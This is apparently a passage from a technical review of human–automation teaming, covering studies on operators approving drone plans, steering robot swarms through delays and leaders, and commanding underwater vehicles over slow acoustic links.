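The starting interval between prompts strongly influenced the settings operators used. They used the dial in 62% of sessions, but the typical setting stayed at or near the default when the starting interval was 30 or 45 seconds. They were more likely to change a 120-second interval, usually to a shorter one. In the earlier experiment, operators had generally been unable to wait the full 120 seconds, perhaps out of boredom.

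Performance also varied substantially with the starting interval, even though this was a default setting that anyone could change. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45. Based on the published test statistics, the starting interval accounts for about 21% of the variation in how sessions ranked on targets found, 21% on tracking and 31% on targets destroyed.

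It is hard to see how the starting interval could have caused these results. Operators opened the planning screen about equally often whatever the starting interval (p = 0.47), and the interval they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. Each session used a different scenario. Clare and colleagues describe the scenarios as similar in difficulty, but if each starting interval always came with the same scenario, a small difference between scenarios could produce the same pattern. The first experiment, where operators could not change the rate, therefore provides stronger evidence against 30-second prompts.

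Utilisation did not differ significantly between the starting intervals (p = 0.32), although it had risen with more frequent prompts when the rate was fixed. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign that operators used the dial to control their workload. In an earlier report on the dial, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings write that more frequent replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. If so, the best interval depends on whether destroying or tracking targets matters more to the mission.

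### Letting operators change the planner's aims

An operator who keeps correcting plans in the same direction may do better to change the planner's objectives. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, with 30 participants who each completed two 20-minute missions. Plans could be scored on five objectives: covering new ground, doing the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group used a planner with fixed scoring, another could choose one objective at a time, and the third could choose any combination. A chosen objective had a weight of 1 and an unchosen one 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 unless the operator chose it.

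In one of the two missions, the operator's orders changed every five minutes. For example, she had to explore first and was not allowed to destroy anything for the first ten minutes.

| Result | Fixed aims | One aim at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the aims per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Most targets found in the first five minutes of the changing mission | No | Yes | No |
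| Operators who destroyed a target when forbidden to | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Highest ratings of own performance and confidence | No | No | Yes |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Choosing a single aim helped when the orders had a single aim, and the type of interface explained about 25% of the variation in targets found during the first five minutes. When the orders had several aims, people with the single-aim interface had to switch aims every 42 seconds on average.

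The forbidden attacks are the most worrying result. Every launch needed the operator's approval, yet this step failed to prevent them. However, only three operators made this mistake, and if the interface made no difference, all three would fall in the same group of ten about 9% of the time.

Operators who could combine aims answered the command centre's questions more accurately than the other two groups. Both groups that could change the aims were better than the fixed-aim group at correcting a target's label after new intelligence arrived. The interface accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in ranking on answer accuracy and 18% on label correction. Choosing the planner's aims may have kept operators better informed about the mission, and it did not raise their utilisation.

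Letting operators choose the planner's aims didn't always make the planner understandable. One participant who could combine aims reported, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Another, who could choose only one aim at a time, complained that some vehicles seemed idle while tasks went unassigned. The study doesn't show whether the complaint was justified, because a plan that looks poor on the map may satisfy constraints that the operator doesn't know about.

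Participants also found 11% more targets in the mission with changing orders than in the one with constant orders, whichever interface they used. The new orders may have helped by reminding them what they were supposed to be doing. A designer could try adding reminders without changing the planner.

### Choosing vehicles by hand or with help

OPS-USERS compares a person and a planner working together with the planner alone. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues compared a person and a planner with a person alone in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*. They also let people assign particular drones to tasks and made some of the drones fail.

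Forty participants worked in 20 pairs, with one member planning for six simulated drones while the other watched the drones' cameras for 20 hidden targets. In the manual condition, the planner assigned every drone herself. In the mixed condition, an algorithm called max-sum proposed the assignments by exchanging messages between drones and tasks about the value of each possible assignment. If the planner assigned a drone to a task, max-sum treated her choice as a constraint and rearranged the other assignments around it. After a drone failed, the software proposed a new plan for the planner to check, change and start.

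Each pair did both conditions twice, first with all six drones working and then with three of them dropping out at unexpected times.

| Measure | Manual | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual assignments, no failures | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Manual assignments, three failures | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Tasks completed, three failures | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Reported workload, no failures | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Reported workload, three failures | 31.0 | 29.9 |

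When there were failures, the algorithm saved planner operators an average of 32 mouse clicks in the mixed condition. They still overrode it about five times in a session of at most ten minutes, so they neither ignored its plans nor accepted all of them.

It is less clear whether it made the search better. The pairs found about the same number of targets either way (p = 0.64). The difference in completed tasks after failures was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), although it was significant for the simpler type of task, flying to a single point. In the mixed condition, the standard deviation was 8.1 tasks, more than the average, so a few pairs probably account for much of the gain.

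In Ramchurn and colleagues' study, the algorithm lowered reported workload by only about one point when drones failed, and raised it by about six points when none failed. Some operators evidently found it tiring to check plans they could have made themselves. One said, "I would watch the next allocation from the corner of my eye."

Interviews also showed that one pin could lead to several more overrides. Operators would replace one drone with another, disagree with how max-sum then reassigned the rest, and correct those assignments by hand too. Some avoided this by sending two drones to an important area in case one was lost. Others wanted to tell the software in advance what to do if a particular drone dropped out.

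Pairs found fewer targets when drones failed, but the study can't isolate the effect of the failures. Although Ramchurn and colleagues varied which allocation method came first, the session with failures always followed the one without. Performance also declined over time, which they attribute to fatigue, so fatigue may account for some of the drop in targets found.

### Newer studies

The 2026 study of *FleetScape* gave six experienced drone pilots mixed-reality headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of a city centre. In seven-minute sessions, the pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones chose which surfaces to inspect without needing approval. Pilots could send them elsewhere by editing their routes, and had to intervene when a drone lost its satellite position and stopped. During pauses in each session, the researchers hid the display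 and asked the pilots what the drones were doing.

The researchers used three trial pilots to estimate how much work each drone creates. A new route took 51 seconds on average, a manual intervention 38 seconds and a take-off 5 seconds. After weighting these times by how often each task was needed, they estimated that a drone required about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds, or 9.4% of the pilot's time. At that rate, 10.6 drones would fully occupy one pilot. The researchers treat that number as an upper bound, and applying the 70% threshold would lower the maximum to about seven.

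| Drones | Predicted share of pilot's time | Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | Reported workload (1 to 10) | Inspection points per drone | Inspection points in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 142% | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

A share above 100% means that some requests wait or go unanswered. With five drones, the pilots edited routes to make the inspection more efficient, but with 15, most left the drones alone and dealt with alarms. "When the fleet size is too large, my priority is to keep everyone safe," one explained. Another instead set routes before take-off to prevent trouble later.

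The fall in output per drone with 15 drones is weaker evidence of overload than it appears. The site had only 532 inspection points, and 15 drones each working at the rate seen with five would have covered 594. If each point counted only once, part of the fall came from a shortage of points to inspect.

*FleetScape* supports the older finding that an operator's attention limits how much she can improve a plan, and adds that she gives up optional improvements first. Its averages come from only six pilots, so they are a rough guide. It also had no condition in which the drones flew without a pilot, so it can't confirm that human changes raise performance. The missions of Robinson and colleagues and the simulations of Chen and colleagues, where human direction or checking improved the results, provide better recent evidence on this question.

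Other new work largely does not measure the operator's contribution. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) presents a system that turns one written sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire, into a mission for several drones. The system was tested in 255 simulated missions with no human participants, and the paper describes its implications for operators as hypotheses. Barr and colleagues asked operators to rate whether an advising agent helped them manage a search and reduced their stress. Such ratings are useful for improving an interface but may not reflect performance, since the most confident operators in the experiment with adjustable aims performed no better overall.

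No study in this group repeats the OPS-USERS comparison with a larger, unselected sample, so the comparison's main result has not been tested directly in 15 years. The planners that operators supervise have changed a great deal in that time.

### Approval every 30 seconds, planning every second

An operator who approves plans every 30 to 120 seconds can't check what a planner does every second. The table uses the OPS-USERS rate of one improved plan every ten seconds. It assumes that new tasks arise at random and that a review takes seven seconds, an invented figure.

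| Approval interval | Planning cycles per approval | Improved plans per approval | Average wait of a new task for the next prompt | Time spent on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 | 1 | 5 s | 70% |
| 30 s | 30 | 3 | 15 s | 23% |
| 45 s | 45 | 4.5 | 22.5 s | 16% |
| 120 s | 120 | 12 | 60 s | 6% |

Reviewing every improved plan would take the operator to the 70% threshold before she identified any targets. A 120-second interval leaves her plenty of time, but a new task then waits a minute on average unless she opens the planning screen herself.

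OPS-USERS makes these intervals workable by requiring approval only for the task list and missile launches, and leaving faster decisions to the vehicles. *GURU* (2026) proposes a similar division for large teams of aircraft, with people responsible for the mission's intent, constraints, exceptions and authorisations. The arrangement fails when an urgent task must be added to the list. If an aircraft over the flooded valley detects a person in the water and every new task needs approval, that person could be left waiting until the operator is next prompted.

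A designer could let the planner add rescue tasks immediately and let the operator cancel them, while still requiring her approval for anything irreversible. The planner could also prompt her when it finds a much better plan, instead of at fixed intervals. Cummings and colleagues used fixed intervals only to control the experiment, and they point out that a planner will count even a 1% improvement as better when a person would consider the current plan good enough. Requiring a larger improvement before prompting her would spare her many of those reviews, but it relies on the planner's score, which can't reflect what only she knows. She would still need to be able to open and change the plan without being prompted.

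## Experiments with operators who take direct control

An operator needs to know which way a vehicle is pointing as soon as she starts steering it, though she can approve a task list without that information. She often takes over because the automation is already having problems. If other vehicles follow or react to the one she steers, her commands disturb them too.

### Losing track while the automation runs

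People supervising automation are often slow to take over when it fails, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An influential 1995 experiment used a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the system failed, participants took longer to decide when they had a poorer grasp of the situation. Lapses of attention, excessive trust, fading skills and reduced feedback may all contribute, but the researchers thought the most likely cause was the switch from actively working through information to passively receiving it. The loss of awareness also depended on how much control participants kept.

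This gave designers a reason to look for arrangements between manual and automatic control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several in a dynamic control task. In the flooded valley, an operator who has been choosing sectors for aircraft 3 may take over more smoothly than one who has only watched it, even though neither has been steering it.

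Delivery drones raise the same problem, because they mostly fly themselves but sometimes need a pilot. *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation* (Grindley, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 of 188 screened publications from several domains. *Avoiding automation surprise*, a related interview study by Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, examines what pilots need to intervene in automated flight, but it concerns one aircraft at a time.

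The most quantitative research on takeovers comes from cars, where the driver is already in the vehicle and has only one to understand. An operator of several drones also has to find the right one and recall what it was doing. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey by Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), reports that people can need up to seven seconds to return to an interrupted task. An aircraft flying at 17.5 metres per second covers about 120 metres in that time. Pilots in the FleetScape trials took 38 seconds on average for a manual intervention, including both the takeover and the work itself.

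*Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review that kept 55 of 143 articles, responds to a concern that there is too little human-factors research on swarms. The main swarm experiments show what happens to the group once a person starts to steer it, but they do not supply the missing takeover times because participants either gave commands from the start or only watched.

### How a swarm agrees on a direction

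A swarm is a large group of robots in which each follows simple rules about its neighbours and none has an overall plan. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) simulated 40 wheeled robots that agree on a direction by averaging their headings, a method called heading consensus.

The operator broadcasts a heading and every robot turns towards it. But each robot misjudges the heading by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 70 or 80 degrees depending on how one reads the published formula, so the robots set off in very different directions. Every two seconds, each robot estimates the headings of its neighbours within four metres and adopts the average of those headings and its own.

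Suppose three robots stand in a line, and the middle robot can sense the outer two, but they cannot sense each other. The table uses invented starting errors to show how far each robot's heading is from the heading the operator ordered.

| Time since the command | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +60° | 0° | −30° |
| 2 s | +30° | +10° | −15° |
| 4 s | +20° | +8° | −3° |
| 6 s | +14° | +9° | +3° |

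The gap between robots 1 and 3 halves in each round, and all three end up about 9 degrees off the ordered heading. If the operator sends a new heading after two seconds, the errors return and the averaging starts again.

The robots also move while they are averaging. Two robots that set off at right angles to each other at half a metre per second move 1.4 metres further apart every two seconds, so they can soon lose sight of each other. If a few robots break away, they have fewer errors to average. If the angles are treated as ordinary numbers, the average of 40 robots would typically be off by 11 to 13 degrees, and the average of six by about 30. A small group that breaks away is therefore likely to head in a different direction and stay separate.

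The operator can switch on spacing rules to hold the swarm together. Robots then move apart when they are closer than 1.5 metres and together when they are more than 3 metres apart. Walker and colleagues let the operator decide when to use these rules because the movements interfere with the averaging. A robot that moves aside to make room appears to its neighbours to be heading that way.

### Commanding a swarm through a delay

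Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to guide the swarm around a field 100 metres square that contained 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. After ten minutes of training, each person did the task under three conditions, in random order.

In one condition, commands and information arrived immediately. In another, each took 10 seconds, so the operator waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. A third condition kept this delay and added a predictive display, which extended each robot's current course to show where it would be when a command sent now would reach it. If an earlier command was still on its way, the prediction stopped at the moment that command would arrive.

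| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the richest area (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups, and rises as the network of neighbours becomes harder to cut. Connectivity was about a third higher with delay than without (p < 0.001), and operators gave 36% fewer commands (p = 0.028). They waited to see the effect of one command before giving the next, which gave the robots more time to agree.

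Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" to mean that a swarm can perform better if the operator lets it settle before giving the next command. Neglect tolerance, by contrast, measures how long an operator can ignore an independent robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. An operator of independent robots should return to each one as soon as she can.

The results support neglect benevolence because the swarm was better connected when operators gave fewer commands. But operators on average gave the most commands and found the most targets in the condition without delay, so the results don't show that less control is better. The delay both made operators wait and showed them old information. A condition with current information and an enforced pause between commands would have separated the two effects.

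Operators also succeeded with different strategies. Walker and colleagues divided the missions into three groups by how often operators followed a heading command with the spacing rules. The swarm was better connected but strayed further from the intended heading in the group that used the rules most. In the group that used them least, the robots reached agreement after 74% of heading commands, but the swarm covered less ground. The number of targets found did not differ between the groups, so operators could favor either accurate steering or cohesion without an obvious loss.

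The predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the targets lost to the delay. The remaining difference from the condition without delay was not statistically significant (p = 0.467), so Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the harm. But with only 21 people, the test could easily have missed a difference of one target. The display also assumed that each robot would keep going straight, which is least accurate just after a command, when headings are still changing. It would need to model the averaging to show the operator how the swarm would settle.

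*Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) gives more direct evidence on how the amount of operator control affects a swarm's performance. In its search task, the robots could spread out automatically or go to points the operator chose. Some human influence was necessary in spaces with many obstacles and narrow passages, but beyond a certain point, further intervention made the swarm perform worse.

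### Choosing the moment for a command

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea of neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. Their definition starts with the rules for how the swarm moves, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a new goal, and one command the operator wants to give. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if at least one such state exists.

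For example, suppose a swarm moves along a line towards a point 100 metres away. Each second it covers distance at a rate of 10% of what remains, so it starts fast and slows down as it approaches. Just as it sets off, the operator learns that it should go to the 50-metre point instead. If she waits t seconds before redirecting it, the total time until it is within a metre of the new goal is

T(t) = t + 10 ln |100e^(−t/10) − 50|

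The formula applies as long as the swarm is at least a metre from the new goal when she gives the command.

| Wait before the command | Total time to the new goal |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 39.1 s |
| 5 s | 28.7 s |
| 6.7 s | 6.7 s |
| 10 s | 35.8 s |
| 20 s | 56.0 s |

If the operator redirects the swarm at once, it slows down early because the new goal is closer than the original one. If she waits, the swarm keeps moving fast towards the original goal and passes the new one on the way, and the best time to send the command is when it reaches the new goal. Any wait shorter than 11 seconds is better than none. But if the new goal were 50 metres behind the swarm, each second of waiting would make the result worse.

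The benefit of waiting in this example comes entirely from how the swarm regulates its speed. If it moved at a constant speed until it arrived, waiting would gain nothing, so a designer could remove the problem by changing the controller. In the 2012 experiment, waiting helped because the robots were still recovering from the last command. Here the swarm has nothing to recover from, and waiting helps because its existing course takes it closer to the new goal. An operator would have to look for different signs on her screen in each case.

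*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) reports a proof that all stable linear time-invariant systems exhibit neglect benevolence, meaning that an operator can sometimes get a better result by waiting before giving a command. Such systems have linear rules of motion that don't change over time, and they settle down when left alone. In one example of robots changing formation, the best time to give the command was at 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a delayed command brought all of them there. Sycara also found that the swarm could meet some deadlines only if the operator delayed the command.

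In the numerical example, a command given 1.7 seconds too early loses 22 of the 32 seconds that perfect timing would save. Nagavalli and colleagues therefore propose that software calculate when the operator should give a command. Hussein and colleagues point out that this calculation is complex, because it requires predicting how long the swarm would take to settle after a command at each possible time. They suggest estimating the swarm's readiness from the time since the last command, its cohesion, and how closely it is following the desired course.

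People can also learn the timing. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, had participants redirect a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to approximate the optimum, and they performed better when the display showed the variables the robots were agreeing on. This is encouraging for trained operators, but each participant had a known goal and one command to time. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, likewise concludes that how a display summarises a swarm significantly affects how well people can control it.

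Most of this work uses simulated robots, but Thome (2014), in a student project also titled *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated neglect benevolence with TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots. The robots were moving into a square when they received a command to form a line. This shows that the calculation can run on physical robots, but not how large the benefit would be outdoors.

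A thesis abstract published by Carnegie Mellon University reports that changing only when some of the robots update can shift the point on which the whole swarm agrees. An attacker might therefore divert a swarm without sending it any false headings, and an operator watching for suspicious commands would not see any.

### Steering through a leader

An operator can steer one robot and let the others follow, instead of broadcasting commands to the whole swarm. *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways for the leader's movement to spread. Under flooding, each robot copies the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that has already done so. Under consensus, each robot adopts the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it senses, and the leader counts like any other neighbour.

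Flooding spreads a leader's change of heading much faster than consensus does. Suppose the leader turns by 90 degrees, and a nearby robot senses the leader and two others that have not turned. Under flooding, the robot turns by the full 90 degrees. Under consensus, it averages four headings, including its own, and turns by only 22.5 degrees. In a comparison Sycara presents, flooding took 20 rounds and consensus took 4,000.

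Walker and colleagues found flooding significantly more effective, with and without sensing errors. Consensus had some advantages at lower speeds, and it kept the swarm better connected and more cohesive. Sycara reports that the swarm was significantly more spread out, as measured by its diameter, when flooding was combined with sensing errors. A likely reason is that robots copying one neighbour also copy its mistakes, while averaging allows mistakes to cancel. An operator who needs a quick turn would do better with flooding, but one who needs the swarm to arrive together may prefer consensus.

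When an operator steers an aircraft that bids for tasks, the planner may have to reassign its work, but the other aircraft don't follow its turns. In a flocking swarm, a robot's neighbours include its heading in their averages and drift after it, which may be unwelcome if the operator only wants to send that one robot to look behind a wall. The interface should therefore let her choose whether the robot she takes over leads the flock or temporarily leaves it. If it leaves, the others should ignore its heading but still avoid colliding with it.

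### Steering through a helper robot

Some groups, such as a flock of birds near a runway, accept no commands. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tested whether a person could move such a group with a robot that acts like a sheepdog. In virtual reality, 24 participants had 90 seconds per trial to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals stayed near their neighbours and moved away from the robot.

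Participants either steered the robot continuously with a joystick or chose from four commands: circle left, circle right, drive and stop. After a command to circle or drive, the robot calculated the flock's outline and stayed outside it, adjusting its path until the next command. Each participant used both methods with both a tightly grouped flock and a loose one.

| Result | Joystick | Commands |
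|---|---|---|
| Animals penned, average | about 10 of 25 | about 20 of 25 |
| Reported workload (21-point scale) | 11.87 | 9.66 |
| Participants who preferred the method | 10 | 14 |

The difference in animals penned is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Both methods did worse when the flock was loose. Yadav and colleagues write that joystick steering was more sensitive to a loose flock, but they found no significant interaction (p = 0.133).

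The experiment shows that good automatic manoeuvres can beat manual steering by people who have had one practice trial, but not how much people contributed by choosing the commands. The software had the positions of the pen and every animal, and its drive command already placed the robot behind the flock. A condition in which the robot chose its own commands would have measured the value of leaving that choice to a person.

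Ten participants nevertheless preferred the joystick, one of them because "I like to have control over the agent at all times." When asked for an ideal design, 14 of the 24 suggested combining both methods, so that they could steer by hand when the commands were not enough. A combined design could help operators fetch stragglers. Yadav and colleagues had the software ignore groups of fewer than three, because a single animal that wandered off could distort the calculated centre of the flock. The operator would therefore have to override the automatic manoeuvre to fetch a lone straggler.

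### When the swarm changes size

The number of vehicles an operator supervises can change during a mission. A takeover leaves one fewer to monitor in the group, a breakdown removes one permanently, and a restored radio link may return several at once. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect a person who is only watching.

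Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours. In each clip one drone disappeared, and they had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people watched between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people watched between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each result with results from clips that had the same number of drones but did not follow a change.

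After a small increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than in the comparison clips. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When the number changed by eight or more, this workload pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

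Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset caused by a large change, and suggest that designers could deliberately use such changes to clear the leftover workload. The evidence for a reset is weak. They predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the comparison level, but the differences in workload became smaller. They also present average differences with error bars instead of statistical tests of each effect. Since large increases lowered accuracy, imposing one on an operator who may soon have to take over a vehicle would be risky.

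Adding vehicles to the operator's display gradually seems safer, at least for workload. If six drones regain contact together, an interface could add them in pairs, provided that none needs urgent attention. The study did not test this, and its participants did not steer or give orders, so it provides little evidence about workload during a takeover.

### Commands that should not wait

An immediate command helps when the swarm has already settled, when its present course takes it away from the new goal, or when something bad will happen before it settles. It does harm when the robots are still agreeing on the last command, especially if they are close to losing contact with one another.

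The operator also has to distinguish errors that will correct themselves from errors that will not. In the three-robot example, the headings differ by 45 degrees after two seconds, which looks alarming. That difference fades without her help, but the shared error of 9 degrees remains however long she waits. Correcting the shared error may still not be worthwhile, because a new heading command brings new errors and could leave the group just as far off course. She should correct it when it is clearly larger than the error a new command is likely to introduce.

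Unlike a heading command, an emergency stop does not require the robots to agree. In the simulation by Walker and colleagues, each robot responded to the stop command by switching off its motors, which a robot that has misjudged the heading by 80 degrees can do as well as any other. The operator also uses a stop to prevent a collision or an injury, not to reach a goal sooner, so it may still be the right decision even if it scatters the swarm.

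To work as intended, a stop command has to reach every robot directly. If the operator stops only a leader, robots that average their neighbours' speeds will slow down gradually. Yadav and colleagues note that if she stops a helper robot, the animals near it may keep moving away. For fixed-wing aircraft, the equivalent of a stop is a holding pattern, with separate heights or positions arranged in advance.

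Delay also makes a stop command less effective. With a delay of ten seconds in each direction, robots moving at half a metre per second travel ten metres between an obstacle appearing and the command arriving, even if the operator reacts instantly. A predictive display can show where the robots will be by then, but not an obstacle that their sensors have only just detected, so the robots need their own rule for stopping when something is in the way. After a stop, the operator has to give a new heading to get them moving again, and the robots then have to reach agreement from the beginning.

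## Underwater vehicles that the operator can rarely reach

In the swarm experiments with delayed commands, each command took ten seconds to arrive, but a command to a submerged vehicle can take minutes or never arrive. The operator therefore has to make many of her supervisory decisions before the dive, including what each vehicle may do alone and when it must return to communication range.

### Sound instead of radio

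Sea water absorbs radio waves so quickly that submerged vehicles can't use the radio links that aircraft depend on. Light can carry a lot of data, but only over short distances, and cloudy water weakens it. Over longer distances engineers use sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. *NemeSys* (2025), which presents a way to code an operator's intentions as compact commands, gives the typical capacity of acoustic links as less than 10 kilobits per second. In trials with MIT, described in *Unified command and control for heterogeneous marine sensing networks*, Schneider and Schmidt (2010) got only 20 to 2,000 bits per second in good conditions, depending on the modem's setting.

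Contact is also intermittent because layers in the water bend the sound and echoes garble the messages. In water about 20 metres deep, Schneider and Schmidt lost contact for tens of minutes at a time, especially beyond several hundred metres. In water 100 metres deep, even the fastest setting worked at up to 1.6 kilometres. Performance could change substantially from one day to the next.

Suppose eight vehicles are surveying the seabed 3 kilometres from the operator's ship. A message takes two seconds to travel each way. The vehicles share one channel, and their signals would interfere if they transmitted together, so they take ten-second turns and each can report only every 80 seconds. A vehicle that develops a fault at a random moment waits 40 seconds on average to report it, 20 times as long as the report takes to travel. Moving the ship another 3 kilometres away would add two seconds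 to each message, while adding eight more vehicles would add 80 seconds to the cycle.

The operator's orders also need time on the channel. If the ship takes a ninth turn, the cycle grows to 90 seconds. In the worst case, the fault occurs just after the vehicle's turn and the operator's order just misses the ship's turn. The order then arrives just over three minutes after the fault, plus the time she took to decide. Signal travel accounts for only four seconds of that delay. If the ship instead took a turn after every second vehicle, an order would wait at most 30 seconds, but each vehicle would report only every two minutes.

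### Short orders with a fixed vocabulary

Schneider and Schmidt built Unified C2 so that one operator could command vehicles of different makes. The operator types values into a form. The software packs them into a coded message and queues it, and the modem sends it when the channel schedule allows. On the vehicle, a second computer supplied by the researchers decodes the order and calculates a heading, speed and depth for the manufacturer's computer to carry out. An acknowledgement on the operator's screen then confirms that the order arrived, but she has to wait for a later status report to see whether the vehicle has changed course.

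The standard order to an underwater vehicle fits 22 fields into 31 bytes because each field accepts only a range of values fixed in advance. A depth between 0 and 100 metres, in whole metres, takes 7 bits, whereas the text "100" takes 24. The order takes about an eighth of a second to send at 2,000 bits per second. At 20 bits per second it takes more than 12 seconds, which is longer than a turn in the example with eight vehicles.

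The coding also limits what the operator can order. If she enters 150 metres in that depth field, the format encodes it as a missing value and the vehicle receives no depth. This stops an out-of-range depth from reaching the vehicle, but the interface needs to warn her that her order no longer includes a depth.

The ship and the vehicle also need identical copies of the message template. Schneider and Schmidt could add a field by editing a few lines of text and restarting the software. They did this in a 2009 trial, when two vehicles had to coordinate how they circled a possible mine and no existing message allowed it. But they sent such updates over Wi-Fi, mostly before the day's dives, so an operator who needs a new kind of order during a dive may have to wait until the vehicle surfaces. Two later trials included a separate message for debugging and safety, which may have given operators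 more freedom.

When a vehicle's turn comes, it sends the type of message with the highest priority, calculated as

P = V(t − τ)/L

V is the importance of that type of message, t − τ is the time since the vehicle last sent one, and L is how long such a message stays useful. Suppose a vehicle is tracking a target, its target reports are 2.5 times as important as its status reports, and both stay useful for the same length of time. The vehicle then sends a status report every third turn, or every four minutes in the eight-vehicle example. With fixed priorities, the operator would get no status reports during tracking and would therefore have little basis for deciding whether to intervene.

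Schneider and Schmidt developed the system over six trials.

| Trial | Underwater vehicles | Surface craft | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCLNET08, January 2008 | 1 | 2 | Engineering test |
| SQUINT08, May 2008 | 1 | 2 | Engineering test |
| GLINT08, July 2008 | 3 | 3 | Detecting targets by listening |
| SWAMSI09, March 2009 | 2 | 0 | Detecting mines with sonar |
| GLINT09, June 2009 | 2 | 2 | Detecting targets by listening |
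| DURIP09, August 2009 | 2 | 2 | Test of cooperation between vehicles |

In SWAMSI09, the operator ordered two vehicles to run a synchronised racetrack pattern, and they exchanged status messages to stay in step. This suits a poor communication link because the operator sends one order and the vehicles make the continuous adjustments themselves. The paper doesn't report how many orders the operators sent, how many failed to arrive or how long the vehicles took to respond.

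### Relays at the surface

A surface craft can pass messages between the operator's radio and a submerged vehicle's acoustic modem. In the first MIT trial, two robotic kayaks followed an underwater vehicle at 100 metres and forwarded its messages to the ship. This gave the sound a shorter, steeper path, which reduced bending and echoes. The kayaks forwarded every important message, and the ship ignored duplicates. This method is crude, but the radio link has at least a thousand times the capacity of the acoustic one, and nobody has to maintain a list of which craft can reach which vehicle.

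In the eight-vehicle example, a relay 100 metres away would cut the acoustic travel time from two seconds to less than a tenth of a second. It would not shorten the 80-second cycle, because vehicles within a few kilometres of one another would still receive one another's signals and have to take turns transmitting. The relay would help mainly by reducing the number of lost messages, each of which causes a delay of a whole cycle.

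Vehicles can also move to restore contact. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in Norwegian waters in which underwater vehicles detected a lost link and moved until they were back in range. This gives the operator another chance to intervene, but the vehicle has to interrupt its survey.

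### Where an order enters the vehicle

A vehicle may refuse an order that reaches it. Correia, Dias and colleagues, in *Operations and Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, describe how this works in an early University of Porto system, where a mission is a series of manoeuvres such as going to a point or following a path. A program called the vehicle supervisor receives each request. If all the vehicle's systems are ready, the supervisor accepts the request and starts a controller for that manoeuvre. Otherwise it returns an error code and the plan fails. The controller checks its own starting conditions. It then reports either an error or, when the vehicle arrives, that it has finished.

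This check covers the vehicle's condition. Unlike the check on the drone that rejects dangerous movements, it doesn't assess whether the order is wise. A refusal also causes a longer delay under water, because the vehicle has to wait for its turn on the channel to send the error code, and the ship then has to wait for its own turn to send the corrected order.

For groups of vehicles, Correia and colleagues add a team supervisor above the individual vehicles. If one vehicle measures a sudden change in temperature, for example, the team supervisor can send others to the same place. The operator can intervene at any level by giving a manoeuvre to the team or to a single vehicle. Even steering by hand, which the laboratory's tethered vehicles allow, counts as a manoeuvre. The operator never takes over completely, because the vehicle supervisor stays in overall control and keeps the vehicle out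 of unsafe states.

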